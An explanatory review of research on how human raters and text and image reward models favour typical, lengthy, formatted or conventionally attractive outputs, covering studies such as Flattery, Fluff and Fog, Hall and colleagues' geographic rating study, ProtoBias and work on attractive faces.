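*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes a version of this test for length. In its original comparisons, the longer answer was almost always the better one by design, and people chose the better one 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed the lengths and had the same people judge the pairs again. If $Q$ is the effect of quality and $L$ the effect of length, the better answer should win with probability $0.5 + Q + L$ before the reversal and $0.5 + Q - L$ after it, so half the drop is an estimate of $L$. If the share fell from 67% to 57%, for example,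 length would account for 5 points and quality for 12. But *JudgmentBench* notes that this doesn't isolate a bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer to a set length may change its quality.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took more care over the rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrite the result to remove it. They paired the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

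People mildly disliked the five features on average, while a reward model scored text with more of them higher. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half the pairs. Lists were an exception, since both people and reward models preferred them.

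The same features look different in ordinary preference data. In the Skywork data on which these reward models were trained, when only one of two answers had list formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Better answers may contain more of both features, making each appear popular unless it is isolated. The HelpSteer test also uses ordinary data, so its $\alpha$ could be positive even if raters would be indifferent to typicality, or slightly averse to it, in a properly controlled pair.

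Skywork also has the highest likelihood figures in Zhang and colleagues' check. List formatting is fairly easy to predict once a list has begun, so it may account for some of the effect.

### Reward models can exaggerate or reverse a preference

People have a fairly modest preference for formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 50,000 votes by users of a public site that compares chatbots. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Users also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 usually favoured the same features more strongly. When two versions of an answer differed only in bold text, GPT-4 favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time.

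A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* describes a reward model that favoured lists 51% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers then added training pairs in which the answer with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the original dataset, and the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Real raters are less consistent than these added pairs, so a 59–41 lean would probably have a weaker effect. Still, how strongly a reward model favours something is a poor guide to how strongly the people who supplied the ratings favoured it.

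Correcting a preference can also overshoot. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a wrong answer to a maths problem and a correct answer that was either concise or wordy. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually picked it when it was wordy. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

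Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They took an answer's likelihood under one language model and subtracted its median likelihood under the others, which removes the predictability common to all the models. The remaining correlation with reward had an average absolute value of about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Likelihood under a single model therefore reflects both general typicality and that model's own style. The HelpSteer result is unlikely to depend much on one model's style, because two base models from different developers gave similar estimates.

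### Follow-up work in 2026

Zhang and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and other researchers now cite the typicality bias as an established finding. For example, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) repeat it in their review of earlier work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* but do not retest it. No one appears to have published a direct replication of the HelpSteer regression, successful or failed.

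Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment is the closest thing to an independent check. They followed two families of small language models through training and had the model at each stage judge pairs of stories, with length held constant. If preference data leaned strongly towards predictable text, models trained on it might be expected to do the same. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point stronger than its base model's. For the pairs that differed most, the margin of error allows an increase of about five points.

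This is only limited evidence against a strong bias in the data. The study used ten story prompts, and its models learned to write answers that raters or other judges prefer, which may not teach them to judge as those raters do. Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories was hard to separate from a preference for stories from later stages.

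For text, there is good evidence that raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the more predictable of two equally correct answers, and that the difference was modest. How much of that difference comes from a preference for typical text is unknown. Based on the dot patterns, we would expect about 54%, so the 59% in HelpSteer could reflect both a real typicality bias and a reward for clear, complete writing.

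### Why the result does not carry over to images

The likelihood of a text depends on its wording as well as its subject. An answer about penguins in conventional sentences can have a higher likelihood than an answer about robins in strange ones. The HelpSteer test doesn't separate wording from subject, and its long prompts probably settled the subject in most cases. Its raters may have preferred conventional phrasing without having any preference about which bird an answer described, which is the preference that matters for the prompt "a bird".

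Raters may like predictable text for reasons that don't apply to pictures. Conventional prose is more helpful because it makes an argument easier to follow, but a well-drawn robin is no clearer than a well-drawn penguin, even though it is a more typical bird. This removes one reason to expect raters to prefer typical images. It would also make such a preference easier to interpret, because clarity wouldn't explain it.

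Roy and colleagues collected human judgements of pairs of typical and less typical images, for 900 prompts about animals, people and objects. But they told raters to judge only which image matched the prompt, and one image in each pair contained an error. The judgements therefore show whether people can recognize the correct image when the wrong one looks more typical, but not which image they would prefer if both were correct.

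A comparable test for images would use an underspecified prompt and pairs of pictures, one of a robin and one of a penguin, matched for sharpness, lighting, composition and style. A separate group would rate how typical each subject is, as Rosch's students did, so that the measure of typicality would not come from a model. Raters would then choose the picture they preferred in each pair. Other pairs would show two equally typical birds, to measure how much the choice depends on the remaining differences between the pictures.

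## How raters' location and background change what they count as typical

The result of such a test could depend on where the raters live. Rosch's students agreed almost perfectly about which birds are good examples of the category, but they all studied in one country. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, had people on three continents judge the same pictures. People living in the region shown tended to accept ordinary-looking pictures of it as representative, while people from elsewhere relied more on its best-known features.

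### Six objects in three regions

Hall and colleagues chose six things found all over the world: bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. The real photographs came from GeoDE, a collection of pictures of objects in everyday settings across many regions. Two image models generated the other pictures from prompts such as "car" or "car in Africa". After screening, 20 raters remained in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia, spread over ten countries.

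For each of 6,600 single pictures, a rater said whether the object was there. If it was, the rater selected every region with similar objects and every region with similar backgrounds. In another 15,300 tasks, the rater saw a reference picture and two others. The rater again checked for the object, then chose which of the two pictures showed an object more like the one in the reference, and which was more appealing. Each task went to one rater from each region, which produced 65,700 sets of answers. Hall and colleagues then discarded about 13% of the comparison answers and 2% of the single-picture answers, because some raters too often overlooked objects in the real photographs.

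Raters who lived in the region shown (insiders) were more likely than outsiders to say that the object and background in a real photograph represented the region. For generated pictures, the overall difference was mixed. Insiders more often accepted things with few signs of where they came from, such as a dog on an ordinary street. Outsiders more often accepted simple cooking pots as Southeast Asian, meat and potatoes as European, and rural scenes with basic infrastructure as African or Southeast Asian. The researchers wrote that insiders tend to pick out realistic qualities, while outsiders tend to pick out "unique, exaggerated identifiers of a region".

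The paper shows the size of the main contrast in a chart but gives no percentages for it in the text. The researchers also selected the examples of disagreement, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its strength.

Twenty-three raters explained in a survey how they had decided what was typical. Raters in all three regions relied on stereotypes. For example, one in Southeast Asia looked for European places that were "classy or elegant", and one in Europe expected that in Africa "houses were not developed". Some had searched the web for pictures to compare, which could introduce common online stereotypes.

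### Common features and telling features

A feature can be common in a region without helping anyone recognize that region. As an invented example, suppose that paved streets appear in 60% of photographs from each of the three regions, while stilt houses appear in 3% of those from Southeast Asia and 0.1% of those from each of the other two. If a photograph is equally likely to come from any of the three, seeing a paved street in it leaves the chance that it came from Southeast Asia at one in three. Seeing a stilt house raises that chance to 3/(3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 94%, even though paved streets are twenty times as common there.

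In these terms, the paved street is typical and the stilt house is iconic. Someone who lives in Southeast Asia knows what most streets there look like, while someone who has never been there mostly knows what sets the region apart. In the categories that Rosch and Mervis studied, the most typical examples also overlapped least with other categories, so they were both typical and iconic. Everyday objects sorted by region can be typical without being iconic, because a bag in Lagos may look much like a bag in Madrid.

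Raters may differ more in what they know than in what they consider typical. A rater in Spain who sees a plain bag may not know whether people in Nigeria carry similar ones, and so does not select Africa. Hall and colleagues also did not ask which picture best represented a region, or which one raters would want from a prompt that named it. They defined "insider" loosely enough to include an Egyptian judging a street in South Africa, which probably made the measured difference smaller than it would be between people who know a place and people who don't.

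The survey is little help in choosing between these explanations. Three researchers sorted the answers by theme, and one theme was the expectation that a picture should be unique to its region. They dropped that theme because they agreed so poorly on which answers expressed it, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the stereotypes theme was 0.72.

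In smaller studies, people also objected to exaggerated features in pictures of their own country. South Koreans in *Back to the Communities* (2025) thought that many of the generated pictures looked more like television drama than real life. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), a workshop participant in Pakistan complained that "Everyone has beards in these photos." The complaint was about beards being the default, which a rater who saw only one of the pictures might not have noticed, because many men in Pakistan do have beards.

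Naming a place in the prompt can make raters look for features that identify it. *CulturalFrames* (2025) describes a picture generated from a prompt about Canadians queuing outside a mall for the Boxing Day sales. Two raters complained that there was no proper queue and that nothing identified the people as Canadian. Most Canadians outside a mall do not look identifiably Canadian, so a model could address the second complaint by adding flags or maple leaves. The two raters gave different scores despite making much the same complaints.

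### What raters found appealing

Raters in different regions agreed less about which picture was more appealing than about which was more similar to the reference. They tended to agree when one picture was clearly worse, and less often when both were high quality, where a mild preference for typical pictures could have more influence.

Hall and colleagues noticed that raters tended to prefer shiny, colourful objects to dirty cars, dull pots and plain bags. This fits earlier evidence that people can like an ideal more than an average. A spotless pot looks nicer than a well-used one, even though the well-used one may be more typical of real kitchens. Some raters also cared more about an attractive background than about the object, especially in one model's pictures of cars, which often had stereotyped settings. Others put realism first, and preferred a dog in the distance to a closer one in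 unnatural colours. Raters therefore sometimes found exaggerated images more appealing and sometimes didn't, and Hall and colleagues do not report how often each happened.

Exaggerated scenery could also displace the object named in the prompt. Raters found one model's pictures the most representative of their regions of any source in the study, but also the most likely to lack the object. Insiders sometimes failed to recognize objects that outsiders accepted. Raters in Southeast Asia did not regard some generated "storefronts in Southeast Asia" as storefronts.

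Hall and colleagues recommend recruiting both insiders and outsiders, because differences between their answers can reveal stereotypes. They also advise developers to tell raters whether to use their own judgement or a fixed definition, and whether to consult outside sources. They warn against reducing disagreements to a majority vote.

### Who rated the main image datasets

Researchers have trained many image reward models on a few public datasets. The table covers four of these datasets, described in *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), *Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) and *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues).

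| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Background given in the description of the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | recruited through an annotation company; number not given | match to the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness, then an overall ranking | 95.8% had at least college-level education; no country |
| HPS v2 | 50 labellers and 7 checkers | match to the prompt, image quality and aesthetic appeal | gender, age and education; no country |
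| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 users of a web app | which of two pictures they preferred for their own prompt | none |
| Multi-dimensional Human Preference | 170 raters and 28 inspectors | aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt, overall quality | none |

None of the four research groups reports where its raters lived, so readers cannot use these descriptions to check for the contrast between insiders and outsiders. However, Wu and colleagues paid their raters in Chinese yuan and warned them about errors in machine translation. Xu and colleagues supplied Chinese translations of the prompts and mentioned "the Chinese cultural environment" in their guidance on nudity. Both pools therefore probably worked in China, judging prompts written largely in English.

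That would have made many raters outsiders to what they were judging. Xu and colleagues expected this because many prompts used words from Western culture, so they told raters to look up unfamiliar terms with an image search. Wu and colleagues gave similar advice for unfamiliar names and content. A rater who compares a generated picture with the first few search results is likely to favour the version those results show.

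The HPS v2 pool was also small and fairly young, with 50 of its 57 members aged about 35 or younger. One person ranked each group of four pictures in the training data. There were 107,515 groups, so each labeller ranked about 2,150 if they shared the work evenly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may reflect the biases of these 57 people.

### What the instructions rewarded

Some of the instructions favoured conventional pictures outright. Xu and colleagues defined fidelity as being true to an object's shape and characteristics, and their examples of errors included a unicorn with several horns and a person eating noodles by hand. The unicorn example is a reasonable way to catch a common fault of image models, but the noodle example treats an unusual way of eating as a drawing mistake. A rater who followed the instructions would have marked down a picture like that even without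 a personal preference for typical pictures.

Instructions could also encourage raters to favor pictures that substitute something more typical for what the prompt describes. Xu and colleagues put fidelity above the match to the prompt in most cases, but allowed exceptions when one picture matched far better. Wu and colleagues told raters to rank a more attractive and realistic picture first even if the other matched the prompt better. In one of their examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns. They rank a cat with elf ears in place of horns first because the other picture is blurred and badly distorted. That is a sensible choice between two poor pictures, but if image models draw ordinary cats better than horned ones, raters who follow this rule will often reward the picture that leaves out the unusual feature.

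Kirstain and colleagues gave their users no such criteria. They invited people through social media to write their own prompts and pick the picture they preferred, with ties allowed. Someone who writes "a bird" while hoping for a penguin can choose the penguin, whereas a paid rater has to guess what the writer wanted. Guessing is difficult. When the researchers' friends and colleagues tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random answers. (Predicting or receiving a tie could earn half a point, so random answers scored above 50%.)

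Users of the app also saw more than two pictures for a prompt. After each choice, a new picture replaced the rejected one, and the dataset averages about 14.5 judgements per prompt. Unlike raters in the other datasets, a user could therefore get tired of robins. This makes Pick-a-Pic a useful place to look for a weaker typicality bias, or even a preference for novelty. However, its users may be unusual in other ways, since people who try an image generator after seeing it on Reddit or Discord are not a random sample of the public.

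### Screening and agreement

Before hiring raters, Xu and colleagues tested how well candidates agreed with the researchers and with other raters, and rejected those who scored low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues disqualified people who often disagreed with the majority in trial ratings. Wu and colleagues compared candidates' ratings with those of their checkers, but could still hire someone who disagreed and gave good reasons. These tests remove careless raters, but can also remove careful ones with uncommon tastes.

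Even after screening, raters often disagreed. Two ImageReward raters chose the same picture in about 65% of pairs. In HPS v2, agreement was 78%, but the test pictures came from models of very different quality. It rose to 93% when one of the weakest models was compared with a good one, and fell to 65% for two successive versions of Stable Diffusion.

These figures would barely register a typicality bias. If every rater has the same chance $p$ of choosing a particular picture, two raters agree with probability

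$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If raters choose the robin 60% of the time, two of them will agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected if they chose at random. A pool of raters could therefore consistently prefer typical pictures even though its members seemed to agree little more often than chance.

### Differences between groups and within them

Few image datasets record enough about raters to compare groups, and the largest relevant one is about harm. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, each defined by a combination of gender, age and ethnicity. These raters judged how harmful they found 1,000 generated pictures, with members of 20 to 30 groups rating each picture.

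The groups differed modestly. A woman gave a higher harm score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. All of these gaps shrank when raters judged how harmful other people would find the picture.

Individual disagreement was much larger. Overall agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rastogi and colleagues had selected pictures that earlier raters disagreed about, so the figure would be higher for ordinary pictures. They also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was highest for young Black raters, at about 1.39. If their agreement with other people was near the overall 0.24, their agreement with each other was only about 0.33. The ratio was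 0.83 for the oldest Latinx and East Asian raters, so they agreed with each other less than with outsiders.

Judgements of harm may not follow the same pattern as judgements of typicality, and knowledge of a place might divide people more sharply than age or gender does. Hall and colleagues could not systematically measure disagreement within a region because only one person from each region did each task. But they found that some insiders rejected real photographs of cooking pots taken by people in their own region, so one rater is clearly too few to represent a region.

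Recruiting a wider range of raters also helps little if the pictures they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a text dataset called Community Alignment, argues that existing collection methods cannot capture some preferences. In the bird example, a rater who would have chosen a penguin cannot show it when both pictures are of robins.

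### How votes can hide a minority

Suppose that raters compare an exaggerated picture of a place with a realistic one. Outsiders choose the exaggerated picture 70% of the time and insiders 30% of the time, and the majority of three independent raters decides. (The percentages are invented, since Hall and colleagues did not ask this question.)

If each outsider independently has a 70% chance of choosing the exaggerated picture, and each insider a 30% chance, a majority of three outsiders will choose it 78% of the time (0.343 for all three plus 0.441 for exactly two). Replacing one outsider with an insider lowers this to 62% (0.49 for both outsiders, plus 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.126 for exactly one outsider and the insider). With three insiders, it falls to 22%.

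The make-up of the panel decides which picture usually wins, and voting then overstates the panel's preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the outsiders' 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85, but a reward model trained only on the winners would learn a gap of about 1.29. With five outsiders on the panel, the exaggerated picture would win the vote 84% of the time.

A smaller difference between groups would matter much less. If outsiders chose the exaggerated picture 55% of the time and insiders 45%, it would win a majority vote 57% of the time among three outsiders and 43% of the time among three insiders. Rastogi and colleagues' results for harm are closer to this case than to the first one.

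The four image datasets mostly avoid the extra exaggeration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of three raters, which can preserve a two-to-one split, and the HPS v2 training data record one person's ranking for each group of pictures. Screening raters by how often they agree with others may be the greater risk. In the 70–30 example, another outsider would agree with the majority of three outsiders about 61% of the time, but an insider would agree only 39%, so the screening would reject the insider first. In practice, most trial pairs probably differ in quality as well, and the insider would agree with the majority more often on those.

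### Whose opinions text reward models match

Developers could also compare a finished reward model with different groups of people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven text reward models with US survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups, where a result of 1 meant a perfect match.

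The match with people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, which combines chatbot conversations with details about the people who had them, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models largely matched the same groups better than others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

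A reward model can match Southerners' opinions even if Southerners didn't supply the ratings. The method turns scores into percentages, so a model that scores all the answers about equally gets nearly equal percentages and matches whichever groups are most evenly divided. The questions were also about politics and society, where typicality has no obvious role. A comparable test for image reward models would use Hall and colleagues' pictures and check whether the scores follow the insiders' choices or the outsiders'.

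## Automatic judges and their pull toward typical images

Raters judge only a small share of the pictures that developers need to score, and programs score the rest. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), developers use reward models to evaluate an image generator's pictures, to filter them, and to fine-tune the generator. Much of the appeal is speed. In a test by Roy and colleagues, PickScore, a reward model trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices, scored 1,800 pictures in under two minutes. A reward model can reproduce the raters' leanings, but it can also have leanings that didn't come from them.

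### How a program scores a picture

The simplest automatic judges are image-text matching models, of which CLIP is the best known. CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers $u$, and the other turns a text into a list $v$ of the same length. Training on captioned pictures from the web adjusts both networks until a picture and its own caption produce similar lists. A picture's score for a prompt is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

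$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between CLIP's lists of numbers for an image and a text is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. CLIPScore, a common measure, is a rescaled version of this number. Nobody rates pictures at any stage of training CLIP or a similar model called BLIP, so both can serve as controls for the effect of ratings.

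Many image reward models are matching models that developers have trained further on preference data. PickScore and HPSv2 started as versions of CLIP, and ImageReward as a version of BLIP. Each still takes a picture and a prompt and returns one score, but the extra training makes differences in score predict raters' choices. So a reward model could score robins above penguins because its raters preferred robins, or because the original matching model already scored them higher.

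Other judges use models that can answer questions about a picture. VQAScore turns the prompt into a question about whether the picture matches it, and the score is the probability that the model answers "yes". A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 can grade a picture on any scale a researcher chooses, but it is much slower. GPT-5 took about five and a half hours to grade the 1,800 pictures.

### Correct penguins and incorrect robins

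Roy and colleagues built a benchmark called ProtoBias to test whether automatic judges score a typical picture above a correct one. Each prompt names a broad category and adds a detail that is easy to check, such as a bird near exactly two pebbles. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once with an atypical member of the category and the correct detail (a penguin near two pebbles) and once with a typical member and a wrong detail (a robin near three pebbles). An image generator draws both versions. Only the penguin picture matches the original prompt, so a judge fails if it scores the robin picture at least as high.

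The changed detail can be a number, a colour, a size or a position. Other language models discarded rewrites that changed anything else. Three generators made the pictures, so the results are less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Two more models checked each picture against its own description rather than the original prompt, so this check did not decide which picture in a pair should win. A person repeated the check on 900 pictures and disagreed with the models about whether to keep 14% of them, so some flawed pictures probably remain in the benchmark.

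The researchers decided for themselves which things were typical, whereas Rosch had asked students to rate them. Their 20 animal contrasts include platypus and dog, and their object contrasts include bean bag and chair. They also treat chopsticks as less typical than a fork, which many people in East Asia would dispute. In the demography pairs, the typical picture is the one that fits a stereotype. A wealthy American counts as typical and a wealthy Nigerian as atypical, and the labels switch for poverty.

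Six people with academic backgrounds judged 900 pairs of pictures, with ties allowed. The majority chose the correct picture in 91% of animal pairs, 86% of demography pairs and 82% of object pairs. CLIPScore, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and GPT-5 all did far worse.

These choices are not evidence of what people like, because the six judges had instructions not to favour a picture for being common, realistic, attractive or prototypical.

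The difference between matching and liking also matters for PickScore, which learned to predict which picture people like. If most users would choose a charming cat over a cockroach with the correct number of branches, a higher PickScore for the cat is a correct prediction. PickScore may then measure taste accurately even though it is a poor measure of whether a picture matches its prompt. The same ranking from CLIPScore would be an error, because CLIP learned to match pictures to text.

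### How much of the failure is due to typicality

An earlier version of the study used 1,000 pairs. CLIPScore failed on 71.6% of them and PickScore on 70.2%. VQAScore and the older general-purpose model GPT-4o each failed on more than 45%, and GPT-5 on 24.1%.

A judge that ignored both the detail and the subject would fail about half the time. Let $q$ be the advantage that the correct picture gets from its detail, and $t$ the advantage that the other picture gets from being typical. In a simple additive model, the judge succeeds with probability

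$$0.5 + q - t$$

CLIPScore succeeded in 28.4% of pairs, so $t$ must exceed $q$ by about 22 percentage points. Failing to detect the pebbles cannot explain this gap, so something about the typical pictures must have raised their scores. For VQAScore and GPT-4o, frequently failing to detect the detail could alone explain the overall failure rates.

That "something" could be the quality of the drawing, for instance, rather than the subject itself, since image generators may draw dogs better than pangolins. Reversed pairs, in which the robin picture is correct and the penguin picture has the wrong number of pebbles, would help to separate $q$ from $t$, but Roy and colleagues report none. Comparing species would also help. The untypical birds include the flamingo, which is easy to recognize, and the shoebill, which few people could name. If judges scored flamingos as high as robins but shoebills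 lower, they would be favouring recognizable birds, not only typical ones.

GPT-5's result needs careful interpretation because it graded each picture from 1 to 4. With so few grades, two pictures often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. In the earlier version, the average score gap across GPT-5's failures was zero for both animals and objects, so it never graded the typical but wrong picture higher in those two domains. GPT-4o's average gap in failed animal pairs was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it often preferred the wrong picture.

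The wording of a test can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested text reward models on everyday moral judgements. Adding a clear instruction to the prompt raised one model's accuracy on the same pairs from 39.4% to 99.6%.

### ProtoScore, a judge trained on the same kind of pair

Roy and colleagues also trained their own judge, ProtoScore, starting from an open model that processes both pictures and text. Training rewarded it for scoring the correct untypical picture above the incorrect typical one. In the earlier version, it failed in 31.6% of pairs, less than half as often as CLIPScore. The current version scored the 1,800 pictures in 3.7 minutes, far faster than GPT-5.

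However, the untypical picture is the correct one in every training and test pair. ProtoScore could do well simply by scoring penguins higher than robins, which would replace one bias with its opposite. Reversed pairs, in which the typical picture is correct, would reveal this too.

There is some evidence that it learned more than that. Winoground, an older benchmark, gives a judge two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. To get an item right, the judge must pick the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. Random scores would succeed about one time in six. ProtoScore got 64.2% of items right, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore and 7.8% for CLIPScore. Choosing the less typical subject would help little here, so ProtoScore probably does take account of details. On TIFA160, which compares judges with human ratings of how well pictures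 match their prompts, it was slightly less accurate than VQAScore (68.4% compared with 71.2%).

ProtoScore's agreement with the human majority on ProtoBias was weak after correcting for chance, but the two can still agree on most pairs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge is right on 80% of pairs and the human majority on 86%. They would agree on about 72% of pairs even if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agreed on 76%, Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure of agreement, would be only about 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low kappa does suggest that ProtoScore and people tend to misjudge different pairs, so its scores predict poorly which pictures people will get wrong.

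### Pictures that are meant to look wrong

ProtoBias varies the subject of a picture, while *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subject and varies how conventionally attractive the picture is. The researchers had a language model rewrite 300 captions from a public collection of photographs so that each requested qualities that usually lower a picture's score under rating guidelines, such as blur, darkness, clashing elements or loneliness. For example, a caption about a red double-decker bus became a request for a dim street where the bus is barely visible.

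Image generators drew a picture from each caption, and the judges scored both pictures against the unusual request. For the bus, the reward model HPSv3 gave the conventional picture 14.56 and the dim one 11.89, although the prompt asked for the dim one. A large vision-language model decided which picture in each pair really fitted the request better, and its decisions agreed strongly with people's (weighted kappa of 0.80).

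The table shows how often each judge chose the better-fitting picture. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well the scores separate pairs where the unconventional picture is right from pairs where it is wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance.

| Judge | Trained on ratings | Correct | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP | no | 97% | 0.89 |
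| CLIP | no | 91% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | yes | 85% | 0.71 |
| HPS (original) | yes | 84% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | yes | 76% | 0.71 |
| MPS | yes | 71% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 57% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38% | 0.39 |

Every reward model did worse than both untuned matching models. HPSv3 did worse than chance, usually giving the higher score to the image that didn't match the prompt, so difficulty with long prompts alone can't explain its results.

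The 91% and 97% accuracies are weak evidence of good judgment because the unconventional picture was usually the right answer. CLIP's accuracy and its F1 score of 0.954 together imply that this was true in at least 90% of pairs, so a program that always chose the unconventional picture would have done about as well as CLIP. AUROC is a fairer comparison because that program would get only 0.5. BLIP and CLIP still have the highest AUROC values, but these are rough because the conventional picture was right in few pairs.

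Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real artworks. The artworks scored significantly lower than AI-generated pictures and, on some reward models, lower than the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, more than two standard deviations below the average of 12.1 for pictures from one recent generator (standard deviation 2.98).

These reward models learned mainly from AI-generated pictures and photographs, so a painting may score low because the material is unfamiliar, not because the models learned a bias against it. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause matters little to users, because training a generator on such scores will discourage those styles either way. This is a fair point about the consequences, but the cause remains open. The low score for *The Scream*, one of the most recognizable paintings in the world, also shows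 that an iconic picture can score badly if it lacks the polish that a reward model favours.

### Why CLIP fails one test and does well on the other

CLIPScore fails about as often as PickScore on ProtoBias, which suggests that ratings do not cause the pull toward typical images. But CLIP beats every reward model on the unconventional pictures, which suggests the opposite. These results are compatible because the tests vary different things.

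A ProtoBias prompt is vague about the subject and precise about a small detail. CLIP's 7.8% score on Winoground suggests that it is bad at such details. If the number of pebbles barely affects the score, the main remaining difference is how well each animal fits the word "bird". The robin's advantage may come from how people write captions. Someone who photographs a penguin will probably call it a penguin, while someone who photographs a small brown bird may just write "bird". CLIP would then learn to associate the word more closely with songbirds. This explanation doesn't depend on raters' preferences, but it hasn't been tested on ProtoBias.

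The unusual requests used by Guo and colleagues explicitly name qualities that affect the whole picture, such as darkness and blur. These are easier to detect than a third pebble, and captions mention them. Both pictures show the same subject, so an association between "bird" and robins doesn't matter. Little would therefore lead CLIP to favour the conventional bus. A reward model might favour it, because its raters were often choosing between a sharp, well-lit picture and a worse one. It may detect the requested darkness and still lower the score for it.

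Automatic judges can therefore have at least two biases that are easily mistaken for a single preference for the typical. One is toward subjects that are central to a category, and CLIP has it without any training on ratings. The other is toward a conventionally attractive finish, and it is much stronger in models trained on ratings.

The gap between 91% and 38% combines the effect of ratings with the effect of a different starting model. Guo and colleagues tested a smaller CLIP than the one PickScore and HPSv2 started from, and they do not list HPSv3 among the reward models derived from CLIP or BLIP.

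### A leaning that ratings probably added

Faces provide the clearest evidence that reward models learn a bias from raters. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The instructions said all four were AI-generated, but two were real photographs. By comparing only the two photographs in each set, the researchers largely removed differences in realism. People tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image fidelity or quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

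Participants did not rank a face significantly higher when it seemed more familiar. The result is therefore closer to a preference for an ideal than for the familiar. Similarly, people preferred a blend of attractive faces to a blend of everyone's faces.

Mannering and colleagues then tested automatic judges for the same preference. They took 100 photographs of faces and used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive". Across the edits, the correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. No other attribute had a stronger correlation with any of these four scores. For CLIP, attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes.

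Editing one attribute can change others, and an edit towards "attractive" may also come out cleaner than an edit away from it. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores still had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

ImageReward had a weaker correlation of 0.30, which disappeared when the researchers replaced "a photo of a face" with a detailed caption for each face. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageReward's raters were told to consider fidelity and the match to the prompt rather than their personal taste, which fits the result of their ranking experiment. But ImageReward also started from BLIP rather than CLIP, which could explain the difference instead. For the other reward models, detailed captions tended to weaken the correlation without removing it. A judge's own biases seem to affect its scores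 more when the prompt is vague.

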